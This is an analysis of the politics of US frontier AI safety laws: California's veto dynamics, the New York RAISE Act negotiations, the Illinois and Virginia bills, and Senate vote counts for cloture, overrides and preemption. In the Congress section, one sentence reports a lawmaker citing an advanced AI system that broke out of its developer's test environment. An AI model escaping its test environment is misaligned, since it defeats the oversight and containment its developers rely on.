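Once Becerra takes office, the veto passes from Newsom to him, along with the power to punish legislators by vetoing their own bills. He will hold that power for at least four years, so legislators would have even more reason to avoid overriding him than they had with Newsom in his last months. But if he wants the bill as much as he suggests, supporters need only ordinary majorities, and he can press reluctant leaders to bring it to the floor.

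Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but he did not name them. Two senators have announced proposals on the subject:

- Josh Becker has proposed a bill to "pace" AI development, which CalMatters calls the first of its kind.
- Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed state safety standards and compulsory safety evaluations.

Other legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a comprehensive set of rules (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it "very possible" that the legislature will introduce and pass something like the November proposals early in 2027. That is a reasonable guess as far as the governor is concerned, but the committees are harder to predict because they have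 not yet seen final text.

### Settling now or waiting

Supporters who can choose between an outgoing governor and the next one have to weigh a firmer offer against more time.

| Route | Who signs | Earliest date in force |
|---|---|---|
| Special session that ends before January 4 | Newsom | Early April 2027 |
| Special session later in 2027 | Becerra | The 91st day after the session ends |
| Ordinary bill in the 2027 session | Becerra | January 1, 2028 |

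CalMatters reported that bills from a special session could take effect immediately, but that requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote. Without an urgency clause, a special session shortens the wait by months but doesn't eliminate it.

The earlier scale of strictness gives a rough idea of how much the delay matters. Suppose that SB 53 rates 3, that Newsom would sign a bill rated 6 now, and that Becerra might sign one rated 7 that takes effect in January 2028. If a supporter values each year under a law by its strictness, a deal with Newsom is worth 30 points over the five years from April 2027. Waiting is worth 32 points if Becerra signs and 15 if nothing passes, so it is the better choice only if the chance of success with Becerra is above about 88 percent. If he would sign a bill rated 9, the threshold drops to 59 percent, so waiting can be worth the risk for a much stricter law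 but rarely for a slightly stricter one.

The deal with Newsom is neither certain nor final, though these numbers are calculated as if it were both. Leaders hadn't agreed to a special session by early December, and a newly seated legislature would have four weeks to pass a complicated bill. Mistakes in a rushed bill could do serious damage because it concerns a power to shut down commercial systems. If a deal did pass, Becerra could still sign a stronger law later. That makes settling more attractive than it looks from the numbers, unless enough legislators are satisfied with the first law to lose interest in a second.

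Waiting is risky because a full session gives opponents hearings, suspense files and months of amendments in which to weaken a bill. Opponents of SB 53 used that time well in 2025. The final law dropped the drafts' provisions for outside audits and protection for contractors, even though the governor's own experts had outlined the bill's approach.

Supporters can prepare for both governors with the same text. They can introduce their bills on December 7, ask leaders for a special session, and carry on under Becerra if they don't get one. Deciding how much to demand is harder. AI Special Session calls for an immediate cap on automated AI research, a measure Newsom's agencies advised against and Becerra has not endorsed. Either governor might refuse to sign the main bill if it included the cap. Supporters could put the cap in a separate bill, and ask Becerra in the weeks before January which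 forms of audit and shutdown power he would sign into law.

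## Getting other governors' agreement: New York, Illinois and Virginia

California's governor can only accept or reject an ordinary bill as the legislature passed it. Governors in New York, Illinois and Virginia can also propose changes after passage, which gives them a way to weaken a bill without vetoing it. In 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, used this power to rewrite most of the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety bill that the state Senate had passed 58–1.

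### The rules in each state

| | New York | Illinois | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Two-thirds of all members: 42 of 63 senators, 100 of 150 Assembly members | Three-fifths of all members: 36 of 59 senators, 71 of 118 representatives | Two-thirds of those present: 27 of 40 senators, 67 of 100 delegates at full attendance |
| Governor's deadline | 10 days, not counting Sundays, or 30 if the legislature is out of session | 60 days | 7 days, or 30 days after the session ends |
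| Way to propose changes | Chapter amendments, an informal agreement | Amendatory veto | Recommended amendments |
| Votes to accept the changes | Majority of all members, on a separate bill | Majority of all members | Majority of those present |

The New York deadlines come from MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Article IV, Section 9 of the Illinois constitution and Article V, Section 6 of Virginia's set the rules for the other two states. An Illinois bill dies if legislators neither accept the governor's proposed changes nor override them. If Virginia's legislators reject the governor's changes, the original bill returns to the governor, who can still veto it.

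The power to propose changes can matter more than the override threshold. In the earlier example, the ideal points were 2 for the governor, 3.5 for the override pivot and 6 for the median legislator. The legislature could enact a bill at 6 over a veto.

If the governor can return the bill with changes that bring it down to 2, a majority would accept them rather than end up with no law, so the override pivot is choosing between 6 and 2. Since 2 is closer to the pivot's ideal of 3.5, the override fails and the governor gets exactly the law they want. The legislature's best defence is to pass a bill at 3.5, because the pivot will then vote to override rather than accept any change.

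| | Law if overrides are used | Law if they never are |
|---|---|---|
| Governor can only sign or veto | 6 | 4 |
| Governor can also propose changes | 3.5 | 2 |

These figures treat the governor's proposal as a final offer. Legislators can also hold out for something better, as New York's did.

### The RAISE Act's six-month wait

New York's Senate and Assembly both passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

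The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, had already made significant concessions. The June 3 version, also published by the New York State Senate, required annual independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. Both provisions were gone from the June 9 version, three days before the vote. Developers had complained about the cost and effectiveness of audits. Bores's office said existing labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

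Hochul did not have to decide that summer. The constitution gives a New York governor only days to act on a bill, but it sets no deadline for the legislature to send it. By long custom, legislators wait until the governor asks. MultiState explains that the RAISE Act's sponsor could ask to have it held because the Senate had passed it first. Holding the bill gave the sponsors time to negotiate, since sending it in June would have forced a quick signature or veto, but it also let Hochul choose the date. She had done the same with a 2023 ban on non-compete agreements, which legislators passed in June. She requested that bill and vetoed it on December 22.

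The RAISE Act reached Governor Hochul on December 9, 180 days after it passed, according to the timeline in PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. She signed it on December 19. Technology companies lobbied during the delay, spending millions of dollars according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a release from Gounardes.

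### What Hochul changed

Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, but legislators rejected it and the talks stalled for a while. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she got the replacement text (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)).

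The final law follows SB 53 on most points, but the legislators won some of their provisions back.

| | Passed in June 2025 | SB 53, which Hochul proposed | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
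| Releasing an unreasonably risky model | Banned | Allowed, with a risk assessment | Allowed, with a risk assessment |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| State office in charge | Attorney general and homeland security division | Existing emergency services office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
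| In force | 90 days after signature | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Dropping the release ban was probably the largest concession, and it made Hochul the second Democratic governor, after Newsom, to reject such a ban. The cut in penalties also matters. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from 2 percent of annual revenue to 0.2 percent.

It is less clear how much the revenue test weakened the law. City & State points out that some developers raise billions from investors while earning very little, and that the original test would have covered them, along with Chinese companies that have lower revenue. MultiState thinks both versions cover the most advanced developers. Both can be right, because today's frontier companies earn far more than $500 million, but a well-funded newcomer could train a frontier model before earning that much.

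The legislators clearly got better terms on incident reports than Hochul had offered. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, whereas her proposal required a report only when one definitely had. Developers must explain in detail in their safety plans how they handle each risk, while SB 53 requires them to describe their "approach". The new office can write regulations, including additional reporting requirements, so New York can tighten some of the rules without another bill.

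Each side described the result as a success. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had wanted. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, thanked Hochul for aligning the bill with California's law. In the model's terms, Hochul offered something close to her ideal point, and the legislators moved her some way towards the strictest law she would sign.

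### How chapter amendments work

A New York governor can't edit a bill, so she agrees on changes with the sponsor and the legislative leaders before signing the original text. The legislature then passes a second bill that makes the changes. These second bills are called chapter amendments, after the chapter number each new law receives. Hochul has used them more than any predecessor, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the practice as an alternative to vetoing bills.

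In her memo on the RAISE Act, Hochul listed the agreed changes and then wrote, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). Legislators introduced the amending bill on January 6, 2026. The Senate passed its version 58–1 on January 28, the Assembly followed on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

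The legislature was in an unusual bargaining position for the three months after Hochul signed the original text. No rule required members to pass the amendments, so they could have kept the stricter law by doing nothing. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, eight days before Hochul signed the changes, so on paper its release ban may have been in force for about a week.

No New York legislature has ever gone back on such a deal, because members would be risking dozens of their own bills to save one. Legislators passed 856 bills in 2025, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025), and at Hochul's usual rate, about 120 of them would need chapter amendments. If the legislature broke one agreement, she could refuse to make any more and veto those bills instead.

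### Why 58 votes did not protect the bill

An override in New York takes 42 votes in the Senate, and 58 senators voted for the RAISE Act. Democrats held only 41 seats, and Cozen O'Connor judged overrides unlikely that year because the party had lost its Senate supermajority. But the RAISE Act had Republican votes and two Republican cosponsors, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, and it would have needed only one Republican if every Democrat had voted to override.

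As in California, Democratic leaders in New York had declined to override vetoes even when their party had enough seats to do so. In January 2024 Democrats held supermajorities in both chambers, and Hochul had just vetoed several major bills. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie ruled out overriding the vetoes and called overrides "nuclear options" (City & State's *Democrats in the NY Legislature have supermajorities. They aren't using them* (2024)).

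The vote also showed less commitment than the tally suggests. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025) records the RAISE Act between a Nassau County property tax exemption, which passed 58–1, and a change to the property tax law, which passed 59–0. Gounardes spoke for a couple of minutes. Nobody debated the bill, and Jeremy Cooney, the only senator to vote no, gave no reason. Seven months later the Senate passed the much weaker version by the same 58–1. Some senators may have been honouring the deal, but near-unanimous votes for both versions give a governor little reason to think the Senate would fight for the stricter one.

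Timing was a smaller obstacle, because New York elects its legislature in even-numbered years. The members who passed the RAISE Act would still have been in office in January 2026 and could have tried to override a December veto. But in December 2022, legislators raised their own pay in a special session just before their terms ended. The Empire Center, a think tank, argued in *Hochul can block legislative pay raise* that they had too little time left to override a veto, despite supermajorities in both chambers.

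Hochul's offer of a bill modelled on SB 53 probably did the most to make an override unlikely. A veto alone would have left supporters with no law, and some might have been angry enough to defy her. Her offer let moderate supporters get most of what they wanted without overriding her. The override pivot faces the same choice in the model when a governor can propose changes.

Hochul had reasons to avoid a veto too. She was running for re-election in 2026, and when she announced the signing, she contrasted herself with a federal government that "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". She couldn't have drawn that contrast after vetoing the bill. This may explain why she made concessions on incident reports after calling her first proposal her best offer.

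### Hochul's veto of AI accuracy warnings

On November 20, 2026, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI platform to display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. The bill was a consumer protection measure and did not address catastrophic risk. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported that the legislature had passed it almost unanimously.

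Assembly member Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them, in 2024. Some platforms, such as ChatGPT, already show this kind of warning. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill anyway, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Hochul on it.

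Hochul objected that the bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". It would have applied to artistic and expressive content that nobody expects to be factual, which she thought might violate federal free speech protections.

This looks like a problem that chapter amendments could fix, for example by exempting creative tools. Vanel said he had tried to write language flexible enough for different platforms and hoped to work out a compromise with her in 2027. Campbell's report doesn't make clear why Hochul vetoed the bill rather than seek amendments. She may have thought that no mandatory notice would survive in court. She may also have found this bill easier to veto because it was less prominent than the RAISE Act and she no longer had an election ahead of her that year.

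The timing helped the governor in this case. The legislature's term ended with the year, so legislators would have had to override her within six weeks. She also had until the end of December to decide on a much more contested bill, a data centre moratorium stricter than the temporary one she had imposed herself. Legislators who wanted her to sign that bill had a reason not to confront her over a warning label.

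### Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, had the easiest passage of any frontier AI safety law so far. It passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. Those totals were 39 and 16 votes more than an override needs. On May 27, 2026, the day of the House vote, Governor JB Pritzker announced that he would sign it (Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). The legislature sent it to him on June 26, and he signed it on July 6, with 50 of his 60 days to act remaining.

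The Illinois law resembles those of California and New York in most respects. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and sets the same penalties as New York. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The law also bars local governments from making their own AI rules. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Some duties begin in January 2027, but the safety frameworks and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

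Legislators in California and New York had dropped audits from their bills. Illinois kept them, partly because the bargaining took place before the vote. Amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets. They addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The emergency agency is part of Governor Pritzker's administration, so his side had a say in the text while legislators were still writing it. Other amendments delayed the audits to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue.

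The industry was also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee in April that the company preferred federal rules but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in developing "aligned frameworks". The technology trade group TechNet objected to the audits, arguing that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Because two of the largest developers supported the bill, TechNet's objection gave Pritzker little reason to resist it.

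The audits are also limited. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company could follow a weak framework and still release a dangerous model, and none of the three state laws bans such a release.

Pritzker could have demanded changes with an amendatory veto. Under this power, an Illinois governor sends a bill back to the chamber where it began with specific recommendations, and each chamber then has 15 days to act. Legislators have three choices:

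1. They can accept the recommendations by a majority of all members, which takes 30 senators and 60 representatives. The bill becomes law once the governor certifies that the new text matches what he asked for.
2. They can override him and enact the original bill with 36 senators and 71 representatives.
3. They can do neither, and the bill dies.

Rejecting the governor's changes takes only six more votes in the Senate and 11 more in the House than accepting them. Democrats held 40 Senate seats and 78 House seats in 2026, enough to override the governor without any Republican votes.

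In *Klinger v. Howlett* (1972), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a governor may not use an amendatory veto to substitute a completely new bill. Hochul's first proposal for the RAISE Act, which replaced the entire text, would probably have broken that rule. An Illinois governor could still seek the same kind of rewrite in private by threatening a full veto.

Pritzker did not need the amendatory veto for SB 315. Even unused, the power may have influenced the text, but his early and public support suggests he simply wanted the law. At the signing, he said Congress and the president should pass something similar.

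### Virginia

Virginia's HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, passed narrowly on February 20, 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. Its supporters had no realistic chance of an override. Democrats held only 21 of the 40 Senate seats and 51 of the 100 House seats, so at full attendance they would have needed votes from at least six Republican senators and 16 Republican delegates.

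Virginia's bill covered ordinary uses of AI, not catastrophic risks. It would have required companies that built or used AI for decisions on jobs, loans, health care, housing or insurance to guard against unlawful discrimination, as Levi and Ridgway (2025) explain in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*. Virginia would have been the second state with a broad law of this kind, after Colorado. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* notes that many saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's law.

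Youngkin called the framework "burdensome", according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*. The National Law Review quotes him as saying it was too rigid for a fast-moving industry and especially hard on small firms without large legal departments. He added that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit linked the veto to the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation in *Virginia governor vetoes high risk AI bill*.

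Youngkin's veto of HB 2094 is poor evidence of what he would have done with a frontier safety bill, because his complaint about small firms would not apply to a law that reserves its main duties for developers with $500 million in revenue. The veto does cast doubt on the idea that bills regulating uses of AI are easier to get signed. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how people use AI, but Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, which regulated specific uses, because of the burden.

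Youngkin could have recommended amendments, such as an exemption for small companies, and a simple majority could have accepted them. Instead, he vetoed the bill hours before his midnight deadline. A governor who prefers some version of a bill to the status quo has a reason to propose that version, as Hochul did with the RAISE Act. Youngkin's choice suggests that he wanted no law on the subject. If so, the legislature could not have won his agreement by changing the bill.

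### What six bills can show

| Bill | Passage margin | Votes to override | Governor's party controls legislature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Senate 30–9, Assembly 48–16 | 27 and 54 | Yes | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Majorities in both houses | 27 and 54 | Yes | Signed |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Senate 58–1, and passed the Assembly | 42 and 100 | Yes | Signed, on condition of a rewrite |
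| AI accuracy warnings (New York, 2026) | Nearly unanimous | 42 and 100 | Yes | Vetoed |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | 36 and 71 | Yes | Signed unchanged |
| HB 2094 (Virginia, 2025) | Narrow in both houses | 27 and 67 at full attendance | No | Vetoed |

Three of these bills passed with nearly unanimous votes in at least one chamber, but each had a different outcome. A huge majority therefore doesn't reliably secure a governor's signature or protect a bill's text. It is impossible to tell from these cases whether a larger majority helps at all, because too much else differed between the bills. The two New York bills are the closest comparison because they had the same governor and legislature, and the size of the majority can't explain why Hochul bargained over one and vetoed the other.

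The order in which the four frontier safety bills arrived may matter more than the votes. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047. The next three became law, and the New York and Illinois laws both drew heavily on SB 53. A governor takes less risk by signing a text that another state has already enacted, and companies that already comply with it have less reason to object. All three laws are built around mandated transparency, which the American Enterprise Institute considers the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast. But public concern about AI also rose over those two years, and OpenAI moved from opposing SB 1047 to supporting SB 315. Either change could also explain why the later bills became law when the first did not.

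Pritzker accepted annual audits in Illinois, which is the best evidence that a governor will sign a stricter bill than SB 53. He had less to lose than Newsom, because few of the companies that would pay for the audits are headquartered in Illinois.

All four frontier bills went to Democratic governors with Democratic legislatures, so they provide no direct evidence about bargaining with a Republican governor. No governor has vetoed a frontier safety bill that had enough votes for an override in both chambers, so we don't yet know whether legislators would override a governor of their own party on such a bill.

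## Counting votes in Congress: 60 to end debate, two-thirds to override

In the states, governors have been the main obstacle to frontier AI safety bills. In Congress, a bill can fail before it reaches the president, because ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 senators. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027. A bill with all their votes will need four Republican senators to end debate and eleven to override a veto by President Trump.

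### Passing a bill by consent or by cloture

The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent in seconds if nobody objects. Party leaders normally check with every senator's office beforehand, so most bills that pass this way are uncontroversial. A single senator can block unanimous consent by objecting and doesn't have to give a reason.

Cloture is much slower, but no single senator can stop it. If opponents use all the time the rules give them, a bill takes roughly this path:

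1. On Monday the majority leader moves to take up the bill and files a cloture motion on that step.
2. On Wednesday the Senate votes on cloture. If 60 senators agree, opponents get up to 30 more hours.
3. On Thursday evening a simple majority agrees to take up the bill, and the leader files a second cloture motion, on the bill itself.
4. The following Monday the Senate votes on cloture again, and supporters need 60 votes again. After that, senators can offer only amendments that are closely related to the bill.
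5. On Tuesday evening, after up to 30 more hours, a simple majority can pass the bill.

That is more than a week of Senate time for one bill, and a major amendment can need its own cloture vote. A leader with a crowded calendar may decide that a bill isn't worth a week even if it has 60 votes. In September 2026 the Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, said he saw no AI proposal close to a vote, citing the short time available and other priorities, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

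### What Ted Cruz's objection proves

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected, and the request failed.

The board would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. The bill's full name is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

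The objection shows that one senator was unwilling to let this bill pass that day without a vote, but not how many others agreed with him. The result would have been the same whether the bill had 99 supporters or 30.

Other evidence suggests that it was well short of 60. Democrats held 47 seats at the time, so even with all of them Warner needed 13 Republicans for cloture. Roll Call named only one Republican senator who wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, Josh Hawley of Missouri, and he had not endorsed Warner's bill. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing, but agreeing to act is much easier than agreeing on a text. His bill was so new that it did not yet have a number.

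Warner probably expected an objection. A senator in the minority can't schedule a vote, but he can make an opponent object in public. Warner's request got Cruz to state his reasons. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws" and that Congress should not legislate hastily.

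Cruz was negotiating a different bill on catastrophic AI risks at the time, so his objection does not show that he opposed every safety law. His objection mattered more than a single vote because, as a committee chair, he could also hold up a bill in the ordinary process, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with him on the alternative.

### The bipartisan bills of 2026

Members of both parties worked on several federal bills in 2026, but by mid-September none had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call.

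| Proposal | Main backers | Main duties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Large frontier developers publish safety frameworks | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, House, July | Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party | Safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | One national standard for catastrophic risk |
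| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Senate | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests advanced models | Apparently leaves them alone |
| Senate talks, September | John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care, with power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

The June draft would have displaced state laws on how companies develop AI but not those on how people use it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) gave California's AB 2013 as an example of a development law. AB 2013 requires all model developers, including startups and open-source projects, to publish summaries of their training data, whereas the draft's transparency provisions would have applied mainly to frontier developers. The draft would not have displaced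 SB 315, the Illinois frontier law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The draft drew criticism from both directions. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

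Trahan and Obernolte moved in that direction with the FRONTIER Act. Its duties vary with the developer's size, and coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, called it imperfect but said Congress needed a bill "that can actually pass". Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

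The changes won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of the audit nonprofit AVERI praised the narrower preemption and strong audit provisions in a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, still objected to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Trahan was still revising the bill in November.

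Narrower preemption may be no milder for California, New York and Illinois, because the FRONTIER Act sets one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, the subjects of the three states' frontier laws. Californians would gain independent audits, which SB 53 lacks, but could lose its whistleblower protections if the federal standard replaced them. California would also lose much of its freedom to pass stricter rules, such as the shutdown powers that Newsom's agencies recommended in November.

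The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids most of this dispute because it is mainly about testing. It would make the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the danger of serious incidents, including loss of human control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and he wanted to make sure it continued. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had a bill closer to Newsom's ideas. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

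### Why the Senate talks stalled

The negotiations between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had the best chance of producing a law in 2026, because they included both the majority leader and the committee chair. The talks built on a bill by Thune and Klobuchar that had cleared committee in the previous Congress.

Their draft was stricter than Cruz's objection to Warner might suggest. It included a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators also wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws.

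Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and raised concerns publicly. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach and wanted independent testing. She also opposed preempting state law with too weak a federal standard.

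By September 29, the day of Warner's request, Cruz and Klobuchar had both said the talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Cantwell's objections will matter more in the new Congress, because the senior member of the new majority party normally becomes chair, and she would then have the power over the committee's agenda that Cruz had in 2026.

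Preemption was the hardest part to settle because Cruz would not accept federal standards without it, and Cantwell would accept it only with strong standards. A deal was possible in principle, but it needed standards strict enough for Cantwell and mild enough for Cruz. It also had to get past two Republicans outside the talks, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who both said in September that AI companies needed no new rules.

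### The 60-vote rule also protects state laws

Supporters of preemption need 60 votes too. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2026, so the preemption law that the White House proposed in March needed votes from at least seven Democrats. In 2025 supporters tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws through a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

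From January, Republicans will hold 44 seats, so a preemption bill will need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes. Opponents need 41 senators to block it, so they could lose 15 of the 56 Democrats and still succeed without Republican help.

Adding preemption to a bill that imposes safety duties may attract Republicans such as Cruz, but it may also drive away Democrats. If ten Democrats refused to vote for the combined bill, the other 46 would need 14 Republicans to reach 60, ten more than if every Democrat supported it. Preemption helps the bill through the Senate only if it gains more Republicans than it loses Democrats.

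### The count from January 2027

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the midterms, giving them their largest majority there since 2009, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026). If every senator votes and every Democrat is in favour, a bill needs the votes of four of the 44 Republicans for cloture and eleven for the Senate to override a veto.

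Not every Democrat will necessarily support a given bill. Each one who doesn't adds one to the number of Republicans needed.

| Democrats voting yes | Republicans needed for cloture | Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4 | 11 |
| 53 | 7 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 17 |
| 46 | 14 | 21 |

A moderate bill could plausibly win four Republican votes. Hawley is an obvious candidate. Thune and Cruz might support something close to the bill they were negotiating, and each could bring others with him. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's claim that AI risk is a "hoax" and was open to turning industry rules into law, but he is retiring and won't be there to vote.

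Winning the eleven Republicans needed for an override is much harder. They are a quarter of the party's senators, and they would have to vote directly against a president of their own party. Opponents need only 34 votes to sustain a veto, so they could lose ten Republicans and still succeed without any Democrats.

In the House, an override takes 290 votes at full attendance. If 240 Democrats voted to override, supporters would need 50 Republicans. In a House with 195 Republicans, that is about 26 percent of them, nearly the same share as in the Senate. With 230 Democrats, supporters would need 60 Republicans, and with 250 they would need 40.

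Passing a bill by simple majority in the House will be easier than it was in 2026. Democrats will have a large majority there, according to *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate* (Phillips, 2026), and Johnson will no longer control the agenda. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' House leader, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. If House leaders bring an AI bill up under suspension of the rules, it will need a two-thirds vote, as an override does. That vote would be a useful early test of whether the House could override a veto, although some Republicans who support a bill on first passage would probably back the president after a veto.

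### Ways to change the filibuster

The Senate's written rules make the filibuster hard to remove, because ending debate on a change to the rules takes two-thirds of those voting. Majorities get around this by setting a precedent, a method often called the "nuclear option". A senator claims that a simple majority is enough to end debate, the presiding officer rules against the claim, and a majority votes to overturn the ruling. The Senate did this for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

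Democrats would need 51 votes to do the same for legislation, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie against them, so they can lose five of their 56 members. At least four have publicly opposed abolition: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), a commentary by the group Expand Democracy, lists them and concludes that abolition is only just possible. If no other members joined these four, it would pass with one vote to spare.

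Lawmakers who want a safety law don't always want a lower vote threshold. Warner would keep a rule that stands in the way of his own AI bill, which is consistent, since he may expect to need the rule when his party is next in the minority.

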